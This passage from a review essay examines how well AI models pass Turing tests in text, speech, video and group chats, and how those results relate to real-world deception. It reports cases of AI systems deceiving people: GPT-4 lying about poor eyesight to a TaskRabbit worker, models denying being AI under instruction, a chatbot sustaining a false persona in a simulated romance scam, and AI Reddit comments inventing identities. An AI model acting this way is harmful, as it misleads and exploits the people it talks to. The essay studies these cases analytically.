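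For age, gender, education and social class, these probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Other probes, which read the model's state at the end of the user's own message, were right 91% to 96% of the time. Accuracy generally rose in the later layers. The researchers took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the words of the conversation.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on that conclusion. It reports that a classifier trained only on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no language model, was right 91% to 98% of the time. The conversations were role-played, and whoever played the users had apparently given them very recognisable ways of writing. A probe could therefore score highly just because the model's internal numbers preserve the wording. The model may still represent its user, but to find out, researchers would need conversations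 in which the wording doesn't reveal the answer.

Later studies face a similar problem. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma and Llama models predicted users' demographic groups better than guessing in some later layers, but guessing is easier to beat than a text classifier.

Another way to test a model's internal picture of the user is to change it and see whether the model behaves differently. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes using this method, called steering, on three small open models. The researchers subtracted the average internal state for one kind of user from the average for another and added the difference to the model's state during a conversation. They compared the effect with that of a random change, since any disturbance might alter the output. Unlike a probe, which shows only that the information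 is there, steering can show that the model uses it.

All of these studies concern attributes like age and gender. A Turing test witness would benefit more from inferring whether the judge is suspicious and what the judge thinks a machine would do. A model might estimate a judge's age accurately but fail to predict what would convince them.

### Experiments that could decide the matter

The most direct experiment would show some judges replies that the model wrote for someone else. Each judge could chat freely with the model for a few minutes and then ask a fixed list of questions. The list would be the same for every judge, because answers swapped between whole conversations wouldn't fit the questions. Half the judges would see the answers written for them, and half would see answers that the same model, playing the same character, had written after talking to another judge.

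If the model relies on a fixed style or general knowledge, it should fool both groups equally often. If it reads its judge, answers written for a particular judge should fool that judge more often. Researchers would need about 350 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 70% to 60%. The comparison with transcript readers and the MindGames calculation are partial versions of this experiment, but neither kept the questions the same and changed only the judge the answers were written for.

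Researchers could also recruit judges with unusual expectations, or create them beforehand with examples. Some judges might expect current chatbots to be sloppy, rude and fond of slang, so the San Diego persona should do badly with them. Half of these judges would mention this expectation early in the chat, and the other half would keep it to themselves. Only a model that adjusts to its judge should do better when the judge mentions the expectation. The prompt would have to let the model change its style, which the San Diego persona prompt largely didn't.

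MindGames similarly gave each target different knowledge and preferences, so that no single message would work on everyone. Its results don't answer the question for Turing tests, because its targets were choosing between policies rather than trying to tell a person from a machine.

ChatGPT 5.2's results in Finnish, with a persona it wrote itself, suggest that the general knowledge can come from the model. But it wrote the persona before the game, so the persona can't reflect anything it learned about the judge. A further experiment could let a model revise its persona after four messages. One version would get the messages from its own judge, another would get four messages from a different judge, and a third would get no messages but the same time to revise. If the first version won more often than the other two, the model must have learned something useful from its judge's messages.

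Finally, researchers could compare the model's estimate of its judge with what the judge thinks. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) uses probes to measure a model's estimate of its user after the user's introduction and again after one, three and six more rounds of conversation. In a Turing test, judges could privately rate their suspicion at the same points, and the probe would have to predict those ratings better than a classifier given only the words. Researchers could then steer the model's estimate from trusting to suspicious. If its replies stayed the same, the model would have an estimate of its judge but wouldn't be using it.

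## Do the results hold in speech, in groups and with people the judge knows?

Most live Turing tests put strangers together for a few minutes of typing in English. Machines also fooled many judges in 15-minute games and in Finnish. Other researchers have changed the conditions much more, by having machines speak, join group chats or imitate someone the judge knew. In these tests, machines mostly did worse than GPT-4.5 had in San Diego, but few of the researchers worked as hard to disguise them.

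### Speech

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. The systems included versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which now have more capable successors.

This was a displaced test, because the judges listened to recordings. In a studio, 28 volunteers talked to the systems about everyday topics for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. Sometimes the volunteer opened with an opinion, such as saying they didn't understand why people shower in the morning, to make the system less likely to answer as an assistant. At other times, someone first told the system to play a role, such as the volunteer's mother discussing an exam grade. For comparison, the researchers used recordings of two people talking. They also made a third set in which text-to-speech software read both sides of a script.

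In an online game, 397 people made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human. They were right 73% of the time overall. They correctly identified speech-to-speech systems 84% of the time, text-to-speech voices 64% of the time and people 70% of the time. No system passed as human more than 31% of the time, and the lowest rate was 7%.

These figures give a d′ of about 1.5 between people and the speech-to-speech systems. In the typed Prolific study of 2024, d′ between people and ELIZA was about 1.2. The judges and the format were different, but people could apparently recognise a 2025 voice assistant by ear at least as easily as ELIZA in text.

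The researchers had also edited the recordings in ways that helped the machines. They removed conversations in which a system said it was an AI, evened out the pauses, and dropped many human conversations with interruptions because most of the systems couldn't interrupt naturally.

To find out what gave the machines away, Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 features, from 1 to 5. The systems scored close to people on remembering what had been said, staying logical and pronouncing words correctly. They did worse on several other things:

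- Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they stressed the wrong words or none.
- They rarely hedged, said "um" or made breathing sounds.
- Their words expressed little emotion, and their voices expressed even less.
- They agreed, apologised and thanked too much, and spoke as if reading formal prose. One system called a plan to spend five days in Korea a "fantastic choice".

The text-to-speech recordings help to separate the effect of the voice from that of the conversation. Some of their scripts were lightly edited transcripts of real people, and GPT-4o wrote the others. The recordings passed as human 36% of the time, compared with 16% for the speech-to-speech systems and 70% for people. An artificial voice therefore made passing less likely even with a good script, but what the speech-to-speech systems said and how they responded also made them less convincing.

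Nine AI models that judged the same recordings were right 45% of the time on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the 430 test recordings had a machine as the second speaker. Several models instead tended to label speakers as human. GPT-4o's audio version correctly identified 96% of the people but only 27% of the speech-to-speech systems and one of the 144 text-to-speech recordings.

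The recordings did contain enough evidence to identify the machines. Li and colleagues trained another model to rate the 18 features and used those ratings to decide between human and machine. This method was right 96% of the time overall and 93% of the time on text-to-speech recordings, a kind not included in training. As with GPTZero and the typed games, software could use clues that most human judges missed.

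### Video calls

A newer system did much better in a live test. According to Tavus' *Griffin*, the web page of an American AI video company, 48% of people who video-called its Griffin model thought it was a real person. According to a Chinese news report, *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), the calls lasted one minute, and 26 of 54 people took Griffin-Lite, a smaller version, for human. Only 2.4% had done so with the company's previous system under the same procedure.

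Griffin-Lite can do some of what Li and colleagues' systems could not. Several times a second, it decides whether to speak, murmur agreement, interrupt or wait, and it generates the voice, face and gestures together. It can also react while the other person is talking. Its main remaining weakness is that it responds more slowly than people do.

With 54 people, the true rate could be from about 35% to 61%. A one-minute call also leaves little time for questions. And 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people would have accepted a real caller as human. Still, the rise from 2.4% is far too large to be luck, and it suggests that the speech results from 2025 are out of date.

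### Groups in which everyone judges

In a group chat, judges share the witnesses with everyone else in the room. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) had 17 people and 19 AI agents chat by text in rooms of four. The participants appeared only as A, B, C and D, and didn't know how many of the others were human. After three minutes of chat with no set topic, everyone, including the AI agents, had to say which of the others were human.

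People were right 72% of the time and AI agents 47%. Di Maio and colleagues state that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, so guessing would have been right one time in eight. But they also report people's accuracy for each model, which makes sense only if they scored each participant separately.

If they did, the 72% is much less impressive, because a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored the same. People found 66% of the other humans, but only half of the participants they named as human really were, so they wrongly named one machine for every human they found. Together with the humans they missed, that makes as many mistakes as there were humans. An accuracy of 72% means that 28% of the judgements were mistakes, so about 28% of the participants they judged were human.

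People did better than guessing, however. They took a machine for a person between 26% and 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 66% for real people. The machines were easier to spot partly because they wrote too much. They sent about 3.5 times as many messages as people did, and their messages were more than three times as long as the human average of 5.3 words. People also misspelled words about twice as often as the machines did. Qwen2.5-14B made the most spelling mistakes of the four models and was the hardest to spot, but with so few models that could be a coincidence.

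The test is weak evidence of how well a machine can deceive a group, because the researchers hardly tried to make these machines deceptive. They used small open models with general-purpose prompts. One prompt described a lazy AI assistant, and another described a 62-year-old librarian who speaks formally and provides "well-structured summaries", nearly the opposite of the San Diego persona. The sample prompts do not mention the test, although the software that ran the rooms described it to every participant on arrival.

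The study also does not show whether a group makes machines easier or harder to detect, because the researchers did not test the same models in private chats as well. A judge in a group can watch how witnesses treat each other, but has less time to question each one, and talkative machines can leave people less chance to speak.

### Imitating someone the judge knows

A friend can judge whether a witness seems like the particular person it claims to be, while a stranger can judge only whether it seems like a person. *Who are you?* describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge chats for up to ten minutes in a shared room with someone they know and a second witness imitating that person.

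The researchers, at the University of Illinois, first ran the game with ten groups of three friends. They gave each group a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and banned unrelated personal questions, so a judge couldn't ask about a birthday present they had given the person. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 games, or 57%, which is not clearly better than guessing. So even friends can find it hard to recognise each other by their typing, at least under these rules.

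The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the study's lead author. He supplied 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software searched the archive for the 50 most relevant passages and added them to the prompt. It also delayed the reply and displayed it at 40 words a minute.

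The judges were 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, all men, who had known him for 2 to 13 years (6.5 on average). They knew that one witness was an impostor, but the researchers had told them the impostor was a friend rather than an AI.

In ten games, the machine competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author. Judges picked the machine in seven, which is not clearly better than chance. Against the author himself, the machine won seven of 20 games (35%), which is compatible with a true success rate from about 18% to 57%.

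The friends in the all-human games had fooled judges 43% of the time when they competed with the real person. The machine's 35% is lower, but the samples are too small to show that it was a worse impostor than a friend. The author also had to carry on two chats at once in those 20 games, which may have made him seem less like himself.

When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. The machine reproduced the author's style but exaggerated it. Judges noticed too many emojis, the same "Yo bruh" three times, and a favourite phrase that came too early. When a judge insulted the machine, it didn't push back, though the author would have. In one game, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party. The machine received the same messages but didn't take up the subject.

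The prompt may have caused some of these failures. It included an instruction to stay on topic, which would discourage arguments, but no information about a game to win or a judge trying to catch the model imitating the author.

*Who are you?* also describes two experiments that suggest familiarity matters. In *Individual Turing Test*, acquaintances of a volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely he was to have written them. Current methods of imitating a person failed with the acquaintances but did far better with strangers. In *IMPersona*, each judge chatted with one partner and decided whether it was really someone they knew. The best machine, trained on that person's messages and given a memory, passed 44% of the time.

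### Captions, colours and eye movements

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared people and machines on conversation and five other tasks. The *Nature Human Behaviour* version covers 72,191 tests, in which 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges assessed answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems. In the main tests, judges saw a finished answer or conversation and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

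| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a caption for an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Saying what a word brings to mind | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour of an image | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Looking around an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

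The averages are all close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they don't all mean that the machines were good at deception. A single colour or word gives a judge very little evidence. In the last task, judges watched a record of where someone's eyes had moved, or of where a program had predicted they would move. As a check, the researchers showed some eye movements over the wrong images, and judges did no better than guessing. People evidently don't know what normal eye movements look like, so a program doesn't need to be very convincing to fool them.

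The conversation results are more informative. When a person and a machine talked to each other, readers recognised 68% of the people and 56% of the machines. When two people or two machines talked to each other, readers recognised 64% of the people and 43% of the machines. (These figures contradict a sentence in Zhang and colleagues' preprint, which says that machines were easier to spot when they talked to each other.) Machines seem to have been easier to recognise when readers could compare them with a person, as one would expect from the three-party test.

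BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Facebook, shows the effect most clearly. Readers judged it to be human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine, but 49% of the time when it talked to a person. The 67% was slightly higher than the rate for people talking to people. A simple classifier, given one sentence at a time, detected BlenderBot more easily than any of the other machines.

When the human witness deliberately imitated a machine in the live part of the project, judges still identified GPT-3.5 every time. Against Llama 3 70B, they became more accurate as the number of exchanges increased.

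### Does it matter whether the conversation is live?

| Test | What the judge had | Machines taken for human | People taken for human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | recordings | 16% | 70% |
| Video call | live call | 48% | no comparison |
| Turing Hotel | live group chat | 26% to 36% | 66% |
| Personal Imitation Game | live chat with both witnesses | 35% | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues, conversation | transcripts | 53% | 66% |
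| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | live chat with both witnesses | 0% | 100% |

Machines did both well and badly in live tests and in tests that used recordings or transcripts. Zhang and colleagues' results differ sharply between the two formats, but they also tested a different mix of machines in each.

The voice seems to matter more. Machines passed 53% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' text transcripts but only 16% of the time in Li and colleagues' speech recordings, although the speech systems were mostly newer. Nobody in either set of conversations was trying to expose a machine. Griffin-Lite's result suggests that developers can remove much of the disadvantage in speech.

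Preparation probably matters too. The Turing Hotel's prompts did little to disguise its machines as people, and Li and colleagues gave most of their systems at most a sentence or two about their role. Tavus built Griffin to behave like a person on a call, and the Illinois researchers gave their system a decade of one man's messages. Judges did not clearly do better than chance against either of these two systems, although both samples were small.

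None of these studies retested a machine that had succeeded in the San Diego tests while changing only one condition. Someone could give GPT-4.5's successor the same persona, have half the judges type to it and half talk to it, and measure how much speech lowers its win rate. Until then, the 73% applies to typed conversations between strangers, and there is no good way to convert it into a figure for phone calls, group chats or messages from a supposed friend.

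## Which parts of deception does the test leave unmeasured?

In their 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen measured a narrow form of deception, although they call the Turing test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people. GPT-4.5 had instructions to pass as human and had to keep up that one pretence for a few minutes with a stranger who lost nothing by believing it.

### Deceiving without instructions

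To find out how often a model would deceive people without being asked, researchers would have to give it some other goal that lying would help it reach, and count how often it lied.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a well-known example from GPT-4's safety tests. As part of its task, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it could hire a freelance worker on TaskRabbit. The worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The testers had GPT-4 write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had poor eyesight. People had set the goal that made lying useful, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. A single anecdote can't show how common such lies are.

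Models reliably follow instructions to hide that they are AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and told them not to reveal that they were AI. They then asked each model five blunt questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model disclosed that it was AI in any of the 300 trials. A fraudster therefore needs only a model that follows instructions, whether or not it is inclined to deceive without them.

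### Is role-play on instruction deception at all?

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot is always playing some character, even when the character is a helpful assistant. In their view, there is no self behind the character with its own beliefs and intentions, so the chatbot can't literally set out to mislead anyone, only play a character who does. They were mainly describing models that developers haven't yet trained to be assistants. GPT-4.5 had a lot of that training, and they say it is unclear how far such training affects their argument.

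Peter Park and colleagues take the opposite view in *AI Deception* (2023). They accept that models adopt many roles in response to prompts, but think this "does little to change the basic dynamics of deception". They consider beliefs and desires useful concepts if they help predict what a model will do, and see philosophical disagreement about them as no reason to delay dealing with the threat.

Much of the dispute is about how to define deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves out intention, as researchers do when they study deception in animals, and defines it as a misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. GPT-4.5's claim to be a 19-year-old easily fits the second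 definition, but whether it fits the first depends on what, if anything, a language model believes and intends.

The judge ends up with the same false belief whether the model is playing a part or has aims of its own, and Shanahan and colleagues agree that the harm can be real. Someone who sends money to a fraudster loses it even if the chatbot was only playing a part. The distinction matters more for predicting what a model will do next. A model that only plays the parts it is given can be expected to deceive when someone casts it as a deceiver, while a model with its own aims might deceive in any part.

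Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider it unclear whether role-play counts as deception. An actor doesn't deceive an audience that knows the lines are fiction, but a poker player who bluffs does deceive an opponent. A Turing test judge is more like the poker opponent, because the judge has agreed to the game but doesn't know which witness is bluffing.

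Smith and colleagues add that a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent is likely to think. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining works. Whether GPT-4.5 is more like the poker player or the dog depends on whether it bases its replies on what the judge is likely to think, which is still unsettled.

A prompt might also change what a model takes itself to be, and then its false answers would be honest mistakes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suspect that Gemini had in some sense come to believe it. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. The San Diego prompts are closer to an instruction to pretend, since they tell the model that it is in a Turing test.

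### False beliefs about other things

A machine witness can win a Turing test by telling every judge the same basic lie, without keeping track of what each judge knows. Many frauds require lies that fit the victim. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, which requires remembering what each of them knows.

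A machine also doesn't need to seem human to change someone's mind. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held with a language model that argued against it. The researchers introduced the model to some people as an AI and to others as a human expert. Both groups became less confident in their beliefs, and the size of the change did not differ significantly between them.

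The label may still affect how people feel about the conversation. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people who thought they were talking to an AI found it less neutral, and more of a threat to their freedom to decide, than those who thought they were talking to a person. Passing as human might therefore give a machine some advantage in persuading people, but a machine can also persuade them without passing.

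Language models are already more persuasive than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that a chat with an AI moved people's agreement with a British policy proposal by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary people moved it by 4.7 points, and people who had come through a four-round persuasion contest moved it by 7.2. But the AI was told to persuade by providing information, and the models in the conspiracy studies were arguing for the truth. These results show that models can change beliefs, but not how well they would persuade people with arguments they had to make up.

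A debate experiment shows most clearly that persuading someone and passing as human are different skills. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Afterwards, people who had faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three times in four. Yet when GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it wasn't significantly more persuasive than people.

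GPT-4's apparent benefit from tailoring its arguments to its opponent is no longer statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the personal facts, and changes the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07.

### Keeping up the story for a week, then asking for something

In a romance scam, the fraudster spends weeks or months building a relationship by text before steering the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues simulated the middle part of such a scam. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and would involve chatting with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a language model, mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet.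 Both followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. The volunteers weren't told that either partner was an AI.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, about ten (46%) installed it for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. They also reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.007), and several described it as an unusually good listener.

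The gap in compliance is less certain than the gap in trust. Chance would produce a difference this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, without a professional scammer's experience or fear of punishment.

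The study doesn't show how much the AI's success depended on passing as human, because no group knew they were talking to an AI. An attentive chatbot that was open about being an AI might have persuaded just as many people to install an app.

To keep the story consistent, the researchers built software that gave the model a fresh prompt each morning with its backstory, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. The software also added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. The model still sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but people accepted its apologies for being forgetful. One participant asked the model whether it was using AI to write its messages, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. A machine may not need a perfect memory to keep up a false identity for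 a week, because people forget things too.

Real scams last longer than these tests and end with a demand for money. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. All 34 of those who discussed AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that an AI ran from beginning to end. The operations left the final stage, when the victim pays, to their most skilled people.

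### Are unsuspecting people easier to fool?

Jones and Bergen regard their results as a lower bound on everyday deception, because their judges were on the alert for a machine.

The best evidence for this comes from the romance-scam study, in which participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one all week. When Gressel and colleagues then revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. This was in effect a three-party test held after the conversations, with a 9% win rate for the machine.

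Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that something was obvious once you know the answer. That may explain why the clues looked so clear afterwards, but not why people picked the right partner. If they had learned nothing useful from the conversations, only about half would have been right. They must have missed the clues or explained them away until they had a reason to look for them. The researchers don't report how many participants would have called both partners human just before the reveal, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

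The debate experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Participants were busy arguing and only had to say at the end whether their opponent was an AI, yet they recognised GPT-4 about 75% of the time. They recognised human opponents only 52% of the time. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.7. In the 2024 Prolific study, where the judges' only task was to identify the witness, d′ between people and GPT-4 was about 0.34. The most likely reason is that GPT-4 was better disguised on Prolific. In the debates, its writing was more analytical and harder to read than people's, and Salvi and colleagues say its style was easy to spot.

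### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments they find persuasive. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it before it went up.

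The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17% of AI comments earned a delta when the models saw only the post, and 18% did when the models also had a guess at the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. As in the debates, personal information made no clear difference. A model trained on the forum's past successes earned a delta for 9% of its comments, and people earned one for about 3% of theirs.

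The comparison with people is rough, because the human figure covers whatever users posted, while each AI comment was chosen over 15 others. The team also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts because users later deleted them.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the AI claimed a social or professional identity or a personal experience that it could not have had. These lies went well beyond claiming to be human, and the models chose them to suit the argument. But the experiment had no condition without invented identities, so nobody knows how many deltas these lies earned.

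The Zurich team reports that no user ever said they suspected an AI had written the comments. This is only weak evidence that unsuspecting people are easy to fool, because the team never asked users whether they had suspected it. Users also had very little conversation to judge, since the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so most people saw only one.

The moderators learned about the experiment after it had ended and made it public in April 2025. The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The forum exists for people to debate each other, and Sarah Gilbert of Cornell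 University worried that they would no longer trust that they were doing so.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that telling users would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university formally warned the lead researcher, called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The team later decided not to publish, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

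The researchers had a point about disclosure, since people who know they may be talking to a machine are no longer unsuspecting. But they could have kept the AI secret from the users and still told the moderators, who say they often help researchers who ask first. The romance-scam study shows another way to run an experiment that hides the AI. Its volunteers agreed to take part in research, an ethics board approved hiding the AI from them, and the researchers told them the truth at the end and let them delete their data.

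### Stakes and outside checks

Judges in a Turing test are more alert than most people online, but they lose nothing by being wrong. Someone about to send their savings to a stranger has a much better reason to think hard. A bonus for correct verdicts, like the one Rahimov and colleagues paid, gives judges something to gain, but none of the tests varied the bonus while keeping the machine the same.

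Judges also can't check anything outside the chat. They can't search for the witness's name, ask for a phone call or show the messages to a friend. Fraud victims can do these things, although such checks protect them less than they used to. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees said scammers routinely reassure doubtful victims with short, face-swapped video calls.

Scammers also choose whom to deceive. The interviewees said they dropped people who kept expressing doubts and concentrated on those who seemed lonely, trusting and well off. A Turing test counts every judge, including the most sceptical. A machine that fooled only one person in ten would do badly in the test but could still make a fraudster a lot of money.

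Jones and Bergen's lower bound is most convincing for casual encounters, where people have little reason to check who they are talking to. It is much less certain once a stranger asks for money, because the victim then has a reason to investigate and ways to do so.

### Expert judges and longer interviews

Nearly all the judges in the live tests were students, paid online workers or volunteers. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and letting judges practise with feedback. They found that knowledge of language models didn't help, but they relied on ordinary participants' reports of their own knowledge, so specialists might still do better. The Loebner Prize used expert judges, but it ended before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

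The best-known proposal for a stricter test comes from a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet against it.

Under their rules, three judges each interview one machine and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate. The interviews total 24 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the longest San Diego games. Each judge says whether each candidate is human and ranks all four by how human they seem. To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

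The bet runs until the end of 2029, and none of the experiments described here meets its conditions. The long interviews would make it a much harder test than a five-minute chat, but it has only three judges. A machine with a 30% chance of convincing each judge would convince at least two of them about 22% of the time. To pass, it would also have to do well enough in the rankings.
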